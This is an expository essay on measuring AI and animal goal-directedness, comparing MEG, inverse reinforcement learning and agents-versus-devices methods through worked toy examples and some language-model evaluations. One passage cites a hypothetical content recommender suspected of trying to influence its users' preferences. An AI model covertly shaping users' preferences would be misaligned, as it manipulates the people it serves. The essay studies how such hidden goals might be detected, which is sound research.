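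Suppose we already know how much the procrastinator cares, and score her with MEG. Finishing the task is worth 1 after subtracting the effort, each day of delay reduces that by 0.01, and each day she can work or wait. (Her choices after finishing make no difference.) She obtains 0.92, which is 92% of the best possible return. Someone who tossed a coin every morning would finish on the second day on average, would almost never miss the deadline, and would obtain 0.988. The procrastinator does worse than chance, so β is about −3.7, and she scores 0.187 nats out of a total predictability of 6.24. Whether a bias lowers the return too little to be noticed depends on how well a random chooser would do in the same problem.

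### Separating the goal from knowledge and reasoning

In all these cases the modeller has the right goal, but the score is wrong because a single number represents every way the agent can fall short of that goal. Rogers, in the post *Goal-directedness*, argues from similar examples that an explanation in terms of goals needs separate parts for the agent's goal, its picture of the world, its knowledge and its reasoning. Rogers starts from the idea that goal-directedness should be mostly independent of competence, whereas simply assuming that an agent maximises its goal will predict an incompetent agent badly.

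Suppose a wasp flies into a trap baited with sugar water. The hypothesis that it wants sugar explains its behaviour reasonably well, but the hypothesis that it wants to be in the trap explains it better, even though there is good reason to think wasps do not want that. Similarly, if a chess program loses most of its games to a stronger one, the hypothesis that it is trying to lose may fit better than the hypothesis that it is trying to win.

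MEG works better for the chess program than for the wasp because its baseline is random play, not an even record. A program that loses nine games out of ten to a strong opponent does far better than random moves would, so its β for winning is positive. If it loses every game, it scores close to 0, since a random mover would lose nearly every game too. A wasp that follows the smell of sugar enters the trap more often than one that flies about at random, so it does worse than chance on a utility function that rewards bringing food back to the nest.

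Rogers proposes to start from the modeller's own description of the world and derive the agent's version of it. The wasp's version differs only in that it overestimates the wasp's chance of getting out again. With this one false belief added, wanting sugar explains the wasp's behaviour much better. Rogers then attaches the goal to the agent's version of the world and adds further layers for what the agent knows about its current situation and how well it reasons. Each layer defaults to perfect rationality, and the explanation records how the agent departs from it.

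Modelling the world as the agent sees it can make a large difference even to a simple score. Rogers describes an animal that cannot tell poisonous berries from sweet ones and avoids both. Eating a poisonous berry is worth −100, eating a sweet one is worth 2, and leaving a berry is worth 0, so eating an unknown berry is a bad bet if more than about one in fifty is poisonous. Suppose one in twenty is. If the modeller assumes that the animal can tell the berries apart, it appears to turn down a sweet berry in 95% of its choices, and it scores 0.010 nats. If the modeller assumes that the animal cannot tell them apart, eating is worth −3.1 on average, so the animal takes the uniquely best action every time and scores 0.693 nats.

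MEG already allows this correction. MacDermott and colleagues define it for decisions that depend on whatever the modeller says the agent can observe. In one of their examples, a mouse knows neither its own position nor the cheese's but can smell which direction the cheese is in. A modeller who knows what an agent cannot see can therefore avoid penalising it for not seeing it, although their algorithms cover only problems in which the agent observes the full state. MEG does not correct for false beliefs or poor planning, such as the wasp's optimism or the planner's short horizon, because the softmax rule uses the true expected utilities.

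Rogers acknowledges a difficulty with these layers. If an explanation may include any amount of faulty reasoning, the reasoning can account for the behaviour without the goal. Rogers takes an illustration from Stuart Armstrong, in which the same behaviour could come from a planner that maximises a reward, a contrarian planner that minimises the opposite reward, or a planner that ignores the reward and does the same thing regardless. The mouse with crossed signals is a small example, since a healthy mouse that avoids cheese would behave the same way.

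Rogers conjectures that any single layer (the goal, picture of the world, state of knowledge or style of reasoning) could explain any behaviour if it were complicated enough, even with the others at their simplest. If so, a fair comparison of explanations has to control their complexity. The softmax rule does this very strictly by allowing only one adjustable number, which keeps it from explaining everything but also makes it fail on the satisficer and the wasp. Models that add a few specific limits on the pursuer fall between the softmax rule and unrestricted explanations.

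### Having a goal and being able to reach it

Rajcic and Søgaard make a related criticism of MEG itself. They say that a measure must distinguish "being optimized toward a goal, and having the capacity to reach it", and that MEG conflates the two. Every agent has limits on what it can represent and do. Their most extreme case is a stone that craves cheese but cannot move, so nothing it does could distinguish pursuing cheese from behaving at random.

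They concede that MEG may already handle the stone, since it scores anything that cannot affect the utility 0. They consider these problems technical and easy to address, unlike their doubts about what counts as a goal. One remedy they mention is to compare an agent with the best it could do given its capabilities, as *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* does. That paper, whose first author, Tom Everitt, also worked on MEG, makes the same criticism of MEG and several other measures. It adds that task performance arguably reflects capability more than goal-directedness.

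MacDermott and colleagues included every level of expected return in their family of policies so as not to assume that only optimal agents are goal-directed. This works for a pursuer whose errors resemble the softmax rule's, such as the mouse that succeeds 80% of the time. But the family contains only one pattern of errors for each level of return. Rajcic and Søgaard's criticism therefore fully applies to the myopic planner and the procrastinator, whose limitations make evidence for a goal look like evidence against it.

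*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* tested how well GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, moved through grids towards a goal square, with the whole grid described in its prompt. On 7 by 7 grids, 97.3% of its moves were optimal, and on 15 by 15 grids, 78.7%. The researchers then trained a small classifier to reconstruct, from the model's internal activations, the map it seemed to be using. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were suboptimal on the real grid were optimal on the reconstructed one. The paper concludes that inaccurate representations of the grid, rather than a lack of goal-directedness, explain a substantial share of the failures.

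Some of those matches are probably luck, since the share was highest (88.4%) in grids with few walls, where two of the four moves are often good, and lowest (37.4%) in the densest mazes. Altering the activations also did not reliably change the model's behaviour, so it is not certain that the model acts on the reconstructed map. But if even half of the matching moves come from a mistaken map, a score computed on the real grid treats much competent pursuit as noise.

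The same model was also biased towards keys. When the researchers placed a useless key in the grid, the model picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves went towards the key. It still reached the goal 98.9% of the time. The researchers suspect that it had learned in training to associate keys with progress in games. This habit would hardly affect a measure based on return, but knowing about it would help anyone trying to predict the model's mistakes.

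### Missing evidence

MacDermott and colleagues reply to worries of this kind that MEG measures what evidence a set of variables provides about a policy's goal-directedness, and that "a lack of evidence does not necessarily mean a lack of goal-directedness". They make this point about a different problem, where a system may be strongly directed towards something nobody thought to measure, so its score for everything else will be misleadingly low. The remedy for that problem is to measure more variables.

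The reply fits the stone and the mouse that always turns right better than it fits the satisficer. Evidence about the cheese is missing for the mouse, because it does the same thing wherever the cheese is, and evidence is missing for the stone too. But the satisficer's recorded behaviour contains 1.099 nats of regularity per choice, and MEG measures only 0.124. MEG misses the rest because of its assumption about errors, so a thousand more choices would not change the score per choice. Rajcic and Søgaard make a similar point about interacting agents, writing that the absence of a measurement may be evidence of an inadequate modelling framework.

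The "missing evidence" reply covers only low scores, so it fails for returns below chance. The mouse with crossed signals scores 0.693, the maximum, and with the sign included, that score is strong evidence for the wrong conclusion.

### When "undirected" is a fair conclusion

A score of 0 means that random choices would have obtained the same return on average. This alone is not enough to conclude that the system is undirected, because four of the five pursuers in the table have the goal and still score below 0.2.

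Total predictability is an upper limit on the score for every utility function, so if it is close to 0, no goal predicts the behaviour well. For example, a mouse that tosses a coin at each junction is not competently pursuing anything that depends on which way it turns. A low score with a large misfit does not show that every goal predicts the behaviour poorly.

One can also check whether the behaviour responds to the goal. For the mice, this means measuring how much their turns reveal about the position of the cheese. The 80% mouse's turns reveal 0.193 nats, the lopsided mouse's 0.274, and those of the mouse with crossed signals 0.693, while the mouse that always turns right reveals 0. This check doesn't depend on how the mouse errs, so it correctly groups the mouse with crossed signals among those that respond to the cheese. It works only if the goal varies from run to run, so it can't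 be used on the satisficer and the myopic planner, which face the same options every time. Changing the options would help with them. If someone removed the option worth 0.8, the satisficer would take the one worth 1.

A mouse that always turns right may still want the cheese. It may have no sense of smell, or it may believe that cheese is always on the right. Testing whether it can find cheese in other circumstances can rule out the first possibility. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* applies this strategy to eight models that were available in early 2025. It first measured how accurately each model could estimate a block's height when that was its only task, then gave the model a larger task that required the same estimates, such as building the tallest tower. Every model took fewer measurements per block in the larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should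 probably measure each block several times, but it measured each one only once and built a suboptimal tower. GPT-4o carried out building instructions almost perfectly when tested on that skill alone, but did no better than other models when it also had to plan.

Here the conclusion that a model is weakly goal-directed rests on evidence that it could have done better, which MEG doesn't require. The researchers point out that they still assume small tasks need less goal-directedness than large ones, and that a model may lack the planning ability to see how the subtasks combine. They also measured directedness only towards the goal in the prompt, but a model trained to keep its answers short may have been pursuing brevity at the expense of the tower.

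False beliefs are harder to rule out, because any behaviour fits any goal if the system's beliefs are odd enough. Dennett's method credits a system with the beliefs it ought to have in its situation, so a mouse that has found cheese on the left a hundred times and still turns right every time does not count as believing that the cheese is on the right. This convention is reasonable, but it excludes beliefs like the wasp's, which a wasp may be unable to correct. A system can therefore fairly be called undirected only relative to a stated list of limitations, once someone has checked that none of them explains its behaviour. The softmax rule allows for only one limitation, unpatterned error, so a low MEG score by itself does not rule out the others.

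## When the goal is fitted too: a bias becomes a goal

So far the modeller has tested each system against one given goal, but often nobody knows which goal to test. MacDermott and colleagues give the example of a content recommender that someone suspects of trying to influence its users' preferences, without knowing in what way. For such cases they define *unknown-utility MEG*. The modeller chooses a class of utility functions, calculates the MEG score for each one, and keeps the highest:

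MEG(class) = max over U in the class of MEG_U

When only β is fitted and the goal is fixed, mistakes that reduce return usually lower the score, so a biased pursuer looks undirected. If the modeller fits the goal too, the best fit may be a different utility function that the mistakes happen to increase. The pursuer then gets a high score for pursuing something it doesn't want.

The fitting algorithm does not distinguish biases from goals. Suppose the class of utility functions gives every state its own utility. The algorithm computes the soft-optimal policy for the current utilities and compares how often that policy and the real system visit each state. If β is positive, the algorithm raises the utility of states that the system visits more often than the policy does, lowers the utility of those the system visits less often, and repeats. A state can therefore gain utility whether the system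 seeks it out or reaches it through a bad habit.

### Two pursuers refitted

The myopic planner takes a reward of 1 instead of moving on to a choice between 3 and 0. Tested against its real goal, it scored 0.028, with a slightly negative β. If the modeller can choose the utility of each place, and assigns 1 to the place with the reward of 1 and 0 to every other place, the planner always obtains the maximum utility, and the model predicts its first step with near certainty when β is large. The score rises to 0.693, the planner's total predictability. The model now fits the planner's behaviour, but it describes an agent whose goal is to be at the place with the reward of 1.

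Watching the planner start from the second junction would not expose the error. It takes the 3 there, and the modeller can predict both choices by giving the place with the 1 a utility of 2, the place with the 3 a utility of 1, and everywhere else 0. To expose the error, someone would have to put the 1 and the 3 side by side. The planner would then take the 3, but the fitted utilities predict that it would take the 1.

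The mouse that always turns right scored 0 when its assumed goal was the cheese, which is on each side equally often. If the utility is allowed to depend on where the mouse ends up, the modeller can assign 1 to the right-hand side and 0 to the left. The mouse then gets the maximum utility on every run and scores 0.693, so a habit that was no evidence of a goal in the first analysis now counts as perfect pursuit of one.

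MacDermott and colleagues recognise the general problem, distinguishing true goals, which keep predicting behaviour when circumstances change, from spurious ones, which predict it only in the circumstances observed. They suggest that measuring how a system responds to interventions might separate the two, but leave this to future work.

### What the utility may depend on

The modeller decides how much of a bias can be fitted as part of the goal by choosing which variables the utility function may depend on, which MacDermott and colleagues call the target variables. If the only target variable is whether the mouse gets the cheese, there are effectively three utility functions, because the score doesn't depend on the units of utility: one is higher when the mouse gets the cheese, one is higher when it doesn't, and one is the same either way. The table gives the scores of five mice for this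 choice of target variables and two others. In all cases the cheese is on each side half the time.

| Mouse | Utility depends on getting the cheese | Utility depends on the side the mouse ends on | Utility depends on that side and on the cheese's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaches the cheese 80% of the time on both sides | 0.193 | 0 | 0.193 |
| Always correct on the right, 60% correct on the left | 0.193 | 0.082 | 0.357 |
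| Always turns right | 0 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| Confuses left and right | 0.693 | 0 | 0.693 |
| Tosses a coin | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the last column, the modeller can choose a separate utility for each combination of cheese position and mouse position. The softmax rule can then match any probability of turning right in either situation, at least in the limit, so every score equals the mouse's total predictability. The score measures how regular the mouse's behaviour is, and would be just as high for a mouse that followed any other fixed rule.

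The lopsided mouse in the second row has a partial bias. Suppose, to keep the numbers finite, that it is correct 99% of the time when the cheese is on the right and 60% of the time when it is on the left. With β at 1, the softmax rule reproduces these rates if the cheese is worth 2.5 and being on the right is worth 2.1. The fitted model describes a mouse that likes the right-hand side almost as much as it likes cheese. But a mouse with a blocked left nostril could behave the same way without preferring either side.

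A refitted goal can describe an agent fairly. The satisficer chooses among options worth 1, 0.8 and 0, and always takes the one worth 0.8. If the utility may be any function of an option's worth, the best fit gives 0.8 the highest utility, and the satisficer scores 1.099, as if it had a peculiar taste for 0.8. If a better option may never have a lower utility, the best fit gives 1 and 0.8 equal utility, and the score is 0.405. This second fit is a fair description of an agent for which anything above a threshold is good enough. The restriction excludes the peculiar taste because someone judged it implausible beforehand.

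MacDermott and colleagues prove a theorem that shows which way the choice of variables pushes the score. Suppose a system's decisions affect some outcome only through certain intermediate variables. The system then scores at least as high for the intermediate variables as for the outcome. The reason is that a modeller can turn any utility function over the outcome into one over the intermediate variables, by giving each of their values the average utility of what follows from it. If a mouse gets cheese only by pressing a lever, it must appear at least as directed towards the lever as towards the cheese. (They call the lever a pseudo-terminal goal, because its behaviour gives no sign that the mouse wants the lever only as a means.)

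Moving the target closer to the decision in this way can raise the score but never lower it. In the extreme case, the utility function is defined over the system's own actions. MacDermott and colleagues note that every deterministic policy then gets the maximum score if the class of utility functions is flexible enough, so measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it outputs would tell us little. They avoid the problem by choosing variables that exclude the system's actions, such as states.

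But in the corridor, the mouse's final position depends on which way it turned, so excluding the actions doesn't help. Larger environments give some protection, because a utility for each square cannot reproduce every policy if many routes lead through the same squares or if wind moves the agent about. It can still reproduce a great deal, though. In CliffWorld, the fitted utility predicted the ε-greedy agent (ε = 0.1) about eleven times as well as the environment's own reward did.

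A modeller cannot just use as few variables as possible either. Some agents receive their goal as an instruction, and MacDermott and colleagues point out that we can fully appreciate their goal-directedness only if the utility is allowed to depend on that instruction. The cheese's position is similar for the mouse. Without it, the 80% mouse in the second column of the table scores 0, but once it is included, the always-right mouse gets the maximum score.

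### Behaviour fixes only a pair

A preference for simple explanations might help identify the real goal among the candidates. MacDermott and colleagues mention penalising complex utility functions as another way to prevent a utility function from merely restating the behaviour. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, by Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann, examines how far simplicity can help.

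They describe an agent by a reward function R and a *planner* p, which turns any reward function into a policy. The planner contains all the agent's rationality and all its biases. A pair (p, R) is compatible with the agent's policy π if p(R) = π. Every reward function belongs to some compatible pair, because one possible planner returns π for every reward function. Observation alone therefore cannot rule out any reward function.

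This ambiguity is worse than the usual ones in inverse reinforcement learning. An observer can narrow down an optimal agent's reward function by watching the agent in more environments. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows the agent's policy in every situation, including those where someone has manipulated the agent, but the ambiguity remains. Testing the myopic planner with the 1 and the 3 side by side refutes one fitted utility function only because the modeller holds the softmax planner fixed.

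The proof that simplicity doesn't help uses Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces an object. Three strange pairs are compatible with any policy, and the mouse that always turns right shows what they amount to:

| Planner | Reward function | The mouse that always turns right |
|---|---|---|
| Indifferent: follows π whatever the reward | 0 for everything | Wants nothing and turns right regardless |
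| Greedy: takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for the action π takes, 0 for any other | Pursues turning right perfectly |
| Anti-greedy: takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for the action π takes, 0 for any other | Hates turning right and always does what it hates |

Applying the planner in any compatible pair to its reward function produces the policy, so a program for the pair can be at most slightly shorter than the shortest program for the policy. A programmer who already has the policy needs only a few more lines to write any of the three strange pairs. All three are therefore among the simplest pairs compatible with the policy.

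Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the sensible pair, the one that matches human judgements of what the agent wants and where it goes wrong, is more complex. They don't prove this, because nobody has a formal definition of "sensible", and a good one would come close to solving the whole problem. They reason that a sensible pair adds information to the policy, since it implies how bad each choice is in each situation, which can't be read off the choices alone. For example, people asked to price goods are swayed by the last digits of their social security numbers, more strongly for chocolate than for wine, and a sensible pair would have to specify by how much. Judgements of what is rational also differ between cultures and individuals, and a person's judgement can change after hearing an argument.

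If we reverse the sign of the reward function and reverse the planner to match, the policy stays the same and the program is barely longer. We therefore cannot use simplicity to tell an agent that competently seeks cheese from one that tries to avoid it and always fails, which is the problem of the mouse with crossed signals.

One objection to the proof is that program length depends on the programming language, so one could invent a language in which the sensible pair has a one-character name. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this and restrict their claim to languages in which basic steps, such as applying a planner to a reward function, are short. Another objection is that running time should count too, since the greedy planner has to run the policy once for every action it compares. They show that the indifferent pair takes no longer to run than the policy, and that the other two become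 nearly as fast if the planner can read the program that computes the reward. Requiring the planner and reward function to be similarly complex would exclude all three pairs, but one could get around this rule by using the indifferent planner in some situations and the greedy one in the rest, which allows the complexity to be split in any proportion.

Looking inside the agent might help where simplicity doesn't. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, a poker player with a strong hand calls her opponent's bet. She may want his money and think, from the cards, that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter him by losing and think, from his confidence, that his hand is better. We could tell which from the program she follows, if we knew what its variables stood for. MacDermott and colleagues similarly suggest that analysing a neural network's internal algorithms could reveal its goals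 more robustly than its behaviour does, though they consider this research to be in its infancy.

### A planner chosen in advance

The modeller avoids this result with the softmax rule by limiting the possible planners, before observing any behaviour, to one for each value of β. Armstrong and Mindermann call this a *normative assumption*, one that observation cannot supply but that any inference about goals needs. They consider noisy rationality too strong an assumption, because it leaves no room for bias, and simplicity too weak, and they hope for something in between.

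The softmax rule excludes only one of the three strange pairs, the one with the indifferent planner, because a softmax planner ignores the reward only when β is 0, and then it acts at random. The greedy planner is a softmax planner with β at infinity, at least when the reward is for each action, and the anti-greedy planner has β at minus infinity. Both of their pairs survive if the utility may depend on the system's actions, which is why every deterministic policy has the maximum score in that case. MEG therefore relies on both the softmax rule and the choice of target variables to exclude trivial explanations.

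With the planner fixed, a penalty on complex utility functions helps in some cases. A utility function that lists the action to take in every square of a large maze is about as complex as the policy, whereas "1 for cheese" is short, so the penalty would favour "1 for cheese". The penalty doesn't help when the bias is simple, because "1 for being on the right" is as short as "1 for cheese" and is a far better fit for the mouse that always goes right.

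There is a good case for fixing the planner by assumption when measuring how goal-directed a system is. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem applies to every behavioural method, so some planner has to come from outside the data. A fixed planner holds all systems to the same standard, and a researcher who wants to know whether training has made a system's behaviour easier to predict from goals of a certain kind may not need to know which goal is the real one. The assumption is more dangerous for an assistant that acts on an inferred goal, because it may optimise for the wrong thing.

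However, the choice of planner affects the degree as well as the goal, which weakens the case. The mouse that always goes right scores 0 or 0.693 depending on the target variables, and a planner that included habits would attribute its regularity to habit in both cases. The high score correctly measures how well some utility function and the softmax rule predict the mouse. It is misleading only if read as showing that the mouse pursues the right-hand side and would try to get there by other means if the corridor changed.

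### Errors that leave the inferred goal intact

Inverse reinforcement learning uses the same behaviour models, and its theorists have worked out precisely when a wrong model does harm. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2023) suppose that an agent turns its true reward function into a policy in one way, while an algorithm assumes that it does so in another. The algorithm finds a reward function that would produce the observed policy under its own assumption. Skalse and Abate use two standards to judge whether this function agrees with the true one. The weaker requires the two functions to have the same optimal policies, and the stronger requires them to rank all policies in the same order.

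Their results cover three behaviour models:

- The model of perfect optimality tolerates no errors by either standard.
- The softmax rule, with each action's value calculated as if the agent acted perfectly afterwards, meets the weaker standard for any agent that gives every action some probability and the optimal actions the highest. It meets the stronger standard only if the agent also follows this rule, perhaps with a different β.
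- The soft-optimal policy, which MEG uses, also meets the stronger standard only if β is the sole thing that is wrong. Skalse and Abate found no intuitive description of the errors it tolerates by the weaker one.

The softmax result covers a useful range of imperfect agents, those whose most frequent action is always the best one. The lopsided mouse, which is correct 99% of the time on one side and 60% on the other, usually goes to the cheese on both sides, so an algorithm would infer a reward function under which going to the cheese is always best. The fitted preference for the right-hand side distorts the ranking of the other policies but not the choice of the best one. The result doesn't cover the mouse that always goes right or the satisficer, because their most frequent action is sometimes not the best.

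A wrong β does no harm because the algorithm can compensate by rescaling the reward, which doesn't change how policies rank.

When the goal is known, MEG's utility function is fixed, so the mouse's reliability has to show up in β, which determines the score. In the corridor, with utilities of +1 and −1, a mouse with a β of 0.1 goes to the cheese 55% of the time and scores 0.005. A mouse with a β of 2 goes there 98% of the time and scores 0.603. An inverse reinforcement learning algorithm would correctly infer the same goal for both. Skalse and Abate show that getting β wrong is harmless when inferring a goal, but β matters for MEG because it measures how strongly the mouse pursues the goal.

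Unknown-utility MEG falls between the two. If its class of utility functions includes every rescaled version of each function, fitting β separately is redundant, because scaling the utilities has the same effect as changing β.

### A wrong discount factor or a wrong picture of the world

Errors in other parameters matter much more. Besides β, a behaviour model needs a discount factor for later rewards and the environment's dynamics, meaning the probability of each next state after each action. Skalse and Abate (2023) show that the common models fail even the weaker standard if either is wrong. At the time, they presumed that a nearly correct discount factor would still give nearly the right ranking of policies.

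In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) measure the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0, when they rank policies the same way, to 1, when they rank them in the opposite order. At 0.5 the functions are roughly unrelated. Skalse and Abate prove that however small the error in the assumed discount factor or dynamics, no algorithm based on the common models can guarantee that the inferred reward function is less than 0.5 from the true one.

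Their example of an agent that can go to a destination directly or by way of a stopover shows why the discount result holds. Suppose we change any reward function by adding 90 for reaching the stopover and subtracting 100 for the step from there to the destination. An agent with a discount factor of 0.9 counts the later 100 as 90, so the changes cancel. It behaves as before, and we cannot tell from its behaviour which of the two reward functions it has. With a factor of 0.89, the same changes make the detour worth 1 more, which can reverse a close decision. Larger changes of the same kind can reverse any decision.

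Skalse and Abate's example for the dynamics is a grid on which an agent that tries to go right may slip diagonally. One reward function gives 1 for any move that ends further right, including diagonals, and −1 for any move that ends further left. A second gives −1 for moving straight right and 2 for each right-hand diagonal, with the signs reversed on the left. If the straight move and the two diagonals are equally likely, trying to go right earns 1 on average under both functions, and an agent would act identically under either. On a grid without slipping, the first rewards going right and the second rewards going left.

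These are worst cases that depend on reward functions constructed to be confusing. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that knowing more about the reward can exclude them. For instance, if only a single step carries a reward, the discount factor no longer affects which policies are optimal. But the biased pursuers described earlier include less contrived cases. The myopic planner has a discount factor of 0, and the wasp in the sugar trap is wrong about the dynamics.

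Testing against a known goal limits this kind of damage because the modeller can no longer explain the agent's behaviour by inventing a reward for the stopover. An agent whose discount factor is slightly off loses only a little return, but its score may still fall a long way, as it did for the satisficer that gave up one hundredth of the best option's value.

Skalse and Abate also prove that a tiny change in the observed policy can produce a large error in the inferred reward function. A mouse that goes to the cheese 51% of the time and one that goes there 49% of the time behave almost identically, but an algorithm would infer opposite goals for them. Setting a minimum size for the reward function doesn't remove the problem. Measuring the degree of goal-directedness helps in this example, because both mice have a MEG of only 0.0002, so nobody would put much weight on either goal.

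### A bias that the modeller knows

A bias can help the modeller infer the goal if the modeller has the right model of the bias. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) studied this in *Human irrationality* by altering the Bellman equation, which defines the value of an action as its immediate reward plus the value of the best course afterwards. Different alterations represent different kinds of irrationality. For example, leaving out everything after the immediate reward would give the myopic planner.

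Chan and colleagues found that a person whose irrationality the observer models correctly can convey more information about the reward than a perfectly rational person can. They explain this by showing that irrationality can increase the mutual information between the policy and the reward, which is how much an observer of one learns about the other. Skalse and Abate report that the experiments used many models from behavioural psychology. Wrong behaviour models sometimes led to large errors in the inferred reward, and the errors shrank as the models became more accurate.

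For example, a mouse can eat a crumb worth 1 now or wait three days for a piece of cheese. An observer knows that the cheese is worth either 2 or 6 to the mouse, with equal probability. A mouse that doesn't discount will wait in both cases, so the observer learns nothing from its choice. A mouse that discounts hyperbolically values the cheese at a quarter of its full worth, 0.5 or 1.5, so it eats the crumb if the cheese is worth 2 and waits if it is worth 6. An observer who knows about the discounting can therefore learn the cheese's value from a single choice, a gain of 0.69 nats. An observer who assumed that the mouse doesn't discount would conclude, if it ate the crumb, either that it had made a mistake or that it valued the cheese at less than 1.

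Softmax errors can be informative in the same way. A perfect optimiser's choices show only which of two options is better, but if an agent follows the softmax rule with a known β, the frequency of its mistakes also shows how much better that option is.

All of this depends on having the correct behaviour model, and by Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem an observer cannot infer that model from the same behaviour that is supposed to reveal the goal. The model has to come from another source, such as tasks in which the observer already knows what the agent wants, and the observer then has to assume that the agent errs in the same way in the new task. Skalse and Abate mention that Rohin Shah and colleagues tried to learn the behaviour model and the reward function in two separate steps and ran into significant practical difficulties.

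## Fixed error rates: the comparison of agents with devices

If the behaviour model has to come from outside the data, it need not be the softmax rule. In *Agents and Devices*, Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) used the ε-greedy rule, under which an agent errs at a constant rate however serious its errors are. They also tested whether a goal predicts behaviour better than a mechanical rule does, whereas MEG compares a goal with random guessing. MacDermott and colleagues name *Agents and Devices* as the earlier work closest to their own.

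The comparison of agents with devices comes from Dennett, who contrasted predicting from goals with predicting from physical make-up. Newton's laws directly explain why a falling stone follows a parabola, whereas a wish to reach the ground would leave the parabola unexplained. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "heat when the temperature is below the setting" and "keep the temperature near the setting" are about equally simple. A mechanical description of the network that proposes moves in the Go program AlphaGo is a long list of apparently arbitrary numbers, while "it wants to win" is short.

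Orseau and colleagues turn this into a calculation with two hypotheses. An *agent* has a goal and takes the best action for it, except when it errs. A *device* reacts to its inputs by a rule that mentions no goal. Each hypothesis is a *mixture*, a weighted average of the predictions of many particular agents or devices. The two mixtures start with a probability of one half each, and Bayes' rule gives

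P(agent | record) = L_agent / (L_agent + L_device)

where L is the probability that a mixture gives to the system's actions, given its inputs.

### The likelihood of an agent

For each candidate goal, the modeller works out which actions are best in each situation. If k of the n available actions tie for best, an agent with error rate ε takes each of those with probability (1 − ε)/k and each of the others with probability ε/(n − k). Unlike in the usual ε-greedy rule, an error here never selects a best action, which let Orseau and colleagues average over ε exactly.

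If B of a system's T actions were best, the likelihood contains the factor (1 − ε)^B · ε^(T − B). Giving every ε from 0 to 1 the same weight and integrating yields

∫ (1 − ε)^B · ε^(T − B) dε = 1 / ((T + 1) · C(T, B))

where C(T, B) is the number of ways to choose which B of the T actions are the best ones. The likelihood also has a factor of 1/k for each best action and 1/(n − k) for each error, because the rule does not predict which of several equally ranked actions the agent will take.

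For a mouse that reaches the cheese in eight runs out of ten, the formula gives a likelihood of 1/(11 × 45) = 1/495, compared with 1/1024 for random guessing. The gain in log-likelihood is 0.73 nats, the same as under the flat prior over success rates, because ε is the failure rate in the corridor. Apart from ties, the likelihood depends only on how many times the agent takes the best action, much as MEG depends only on the return. Changing the units of utility has no effect on it, since multiplying the utilities by 2 does not change which action is best.

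Orseau and colleagues tested the method in a gridworld with walls and four balloons (red, green, blue and magenta). Each balloon has one candidate goal, which has a weight of 1/4 and gives a reward of 1 for reaching that balloon and 0 elsewhere. For a general version, they suggest including every computable goal and giving more weight to goals with shorter descriptions, following Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction.

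### The likelihood of a device

A device in this gridworld chooses its move based only on the kind of cell in front of it (wall, empty or one of the four balloons) and its last move. This gives 24 contexts (6 kinds of cell × 4 last moves). With four possible moves in each context, there are 4²⁴ possible rules, nearly 300 trillion. A wall-following device, for example, keeps moving in the same direction and turns when it faces a wall.

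Devices can be noisy too. Each context has its own probabilities for the four moves, and the mixture averages over all possible values of these probabilities. As a result, if a context has come up m times and led to a certain move j times, the mixture gives that move a probability of (j + 1)/(m + 4) the next time. A move that the system always makes in a given context has a probability of 1/4 at first, then 2/5, then 1/2, and so on. The first six identical reactions in a context have a combined probability of 1/84, which is a log loss of 4.43 nats, compared with 8.32 nats for random guessing.

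### Five trajectories

The table gives the negative log-likelihood of each trajectory in nats, so a lower figure means a better fit. Where the paper states the number of steps, the last column gives the negative log-likelihood under random guessing, which is log 4 per step.

| Trajectory | Device | Agent | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 | 34.66 |
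| Goes straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | – |
| Takes 66 steps to the blue balloon where 36 would do | 83.53 | 72.04 | 91.50 |
| Follows the walls | 20.09 | 45.55 | – |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 | 138.63 |

The odds that the circling system is a device are about 290 million to one. It reacts the same way whenever a context recurs, and its loop leads away from each balloon about as often as towards it. The agent mixture does worse than random guessing because it spreads its probability over four goals and every error rate, none of which fits.

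The odds that the system going straight to the magenta balloon is an agent rather than a device are about 940 to one. The roundabout route to the blue balloon gives stronger evidence, about 98,000 to one, although that system is much less competent. Assuming it never bumped into a wall, it took 51 steps towards the balloon and 15 away from it. Orseau and colleagues attribute the stronger evidence to the balloon being hard to reach, which makes up for the detours. A longer record also gives the two hypotheses more steps on which their predictions can differ.

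The comparison classifies the wall-follower as a device by a margin of 25.46 nats. (The paper prints 17.24 for the agent's negative log-probability, which is inconsistent with its own likelihoods, but the classification is the same either way.) Orseau and colleagues remark that one might be tempted to say that the system wants to avoid walls. Avoiding walls was not among the four candidate goals, so the experiment does not show how well that explanation would have done.

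The method gives the random walker a 0.92 probability of being a device. This is weak evidence about what the walker is, because both mixtures predict its behavior worse than random guessing does and the method has no third hypothesis.

### A change of goal

Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe (2009), in *Action Understanding as Inverse Planning*, describe a woman who walks down the street, stops, turns and runs the other way. She may be moving erratically towards her goal, have changed her mind, or have finished an errand that nobody noticed. Their models of how observers interpret such scenes allow goals to change over time and assume that errors follow the softmax rule.

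Orseau and colleagues tested a similar case, in which the system heads for one balloon, turns away before reaching it and goes to another. The device mixture has a negative log-likelihood of 64.49. An agent mixture in which each agent keeps one goal throughout has 92.14, so the odds are about a trillion to one that the system is a device. If agents can switch goals, the agent mixture's figure falls to 30.30, and the odds are about 700 trillion to one that the system is an agent. The moves, the four candidate goals and the device model are the same in both comparisons.

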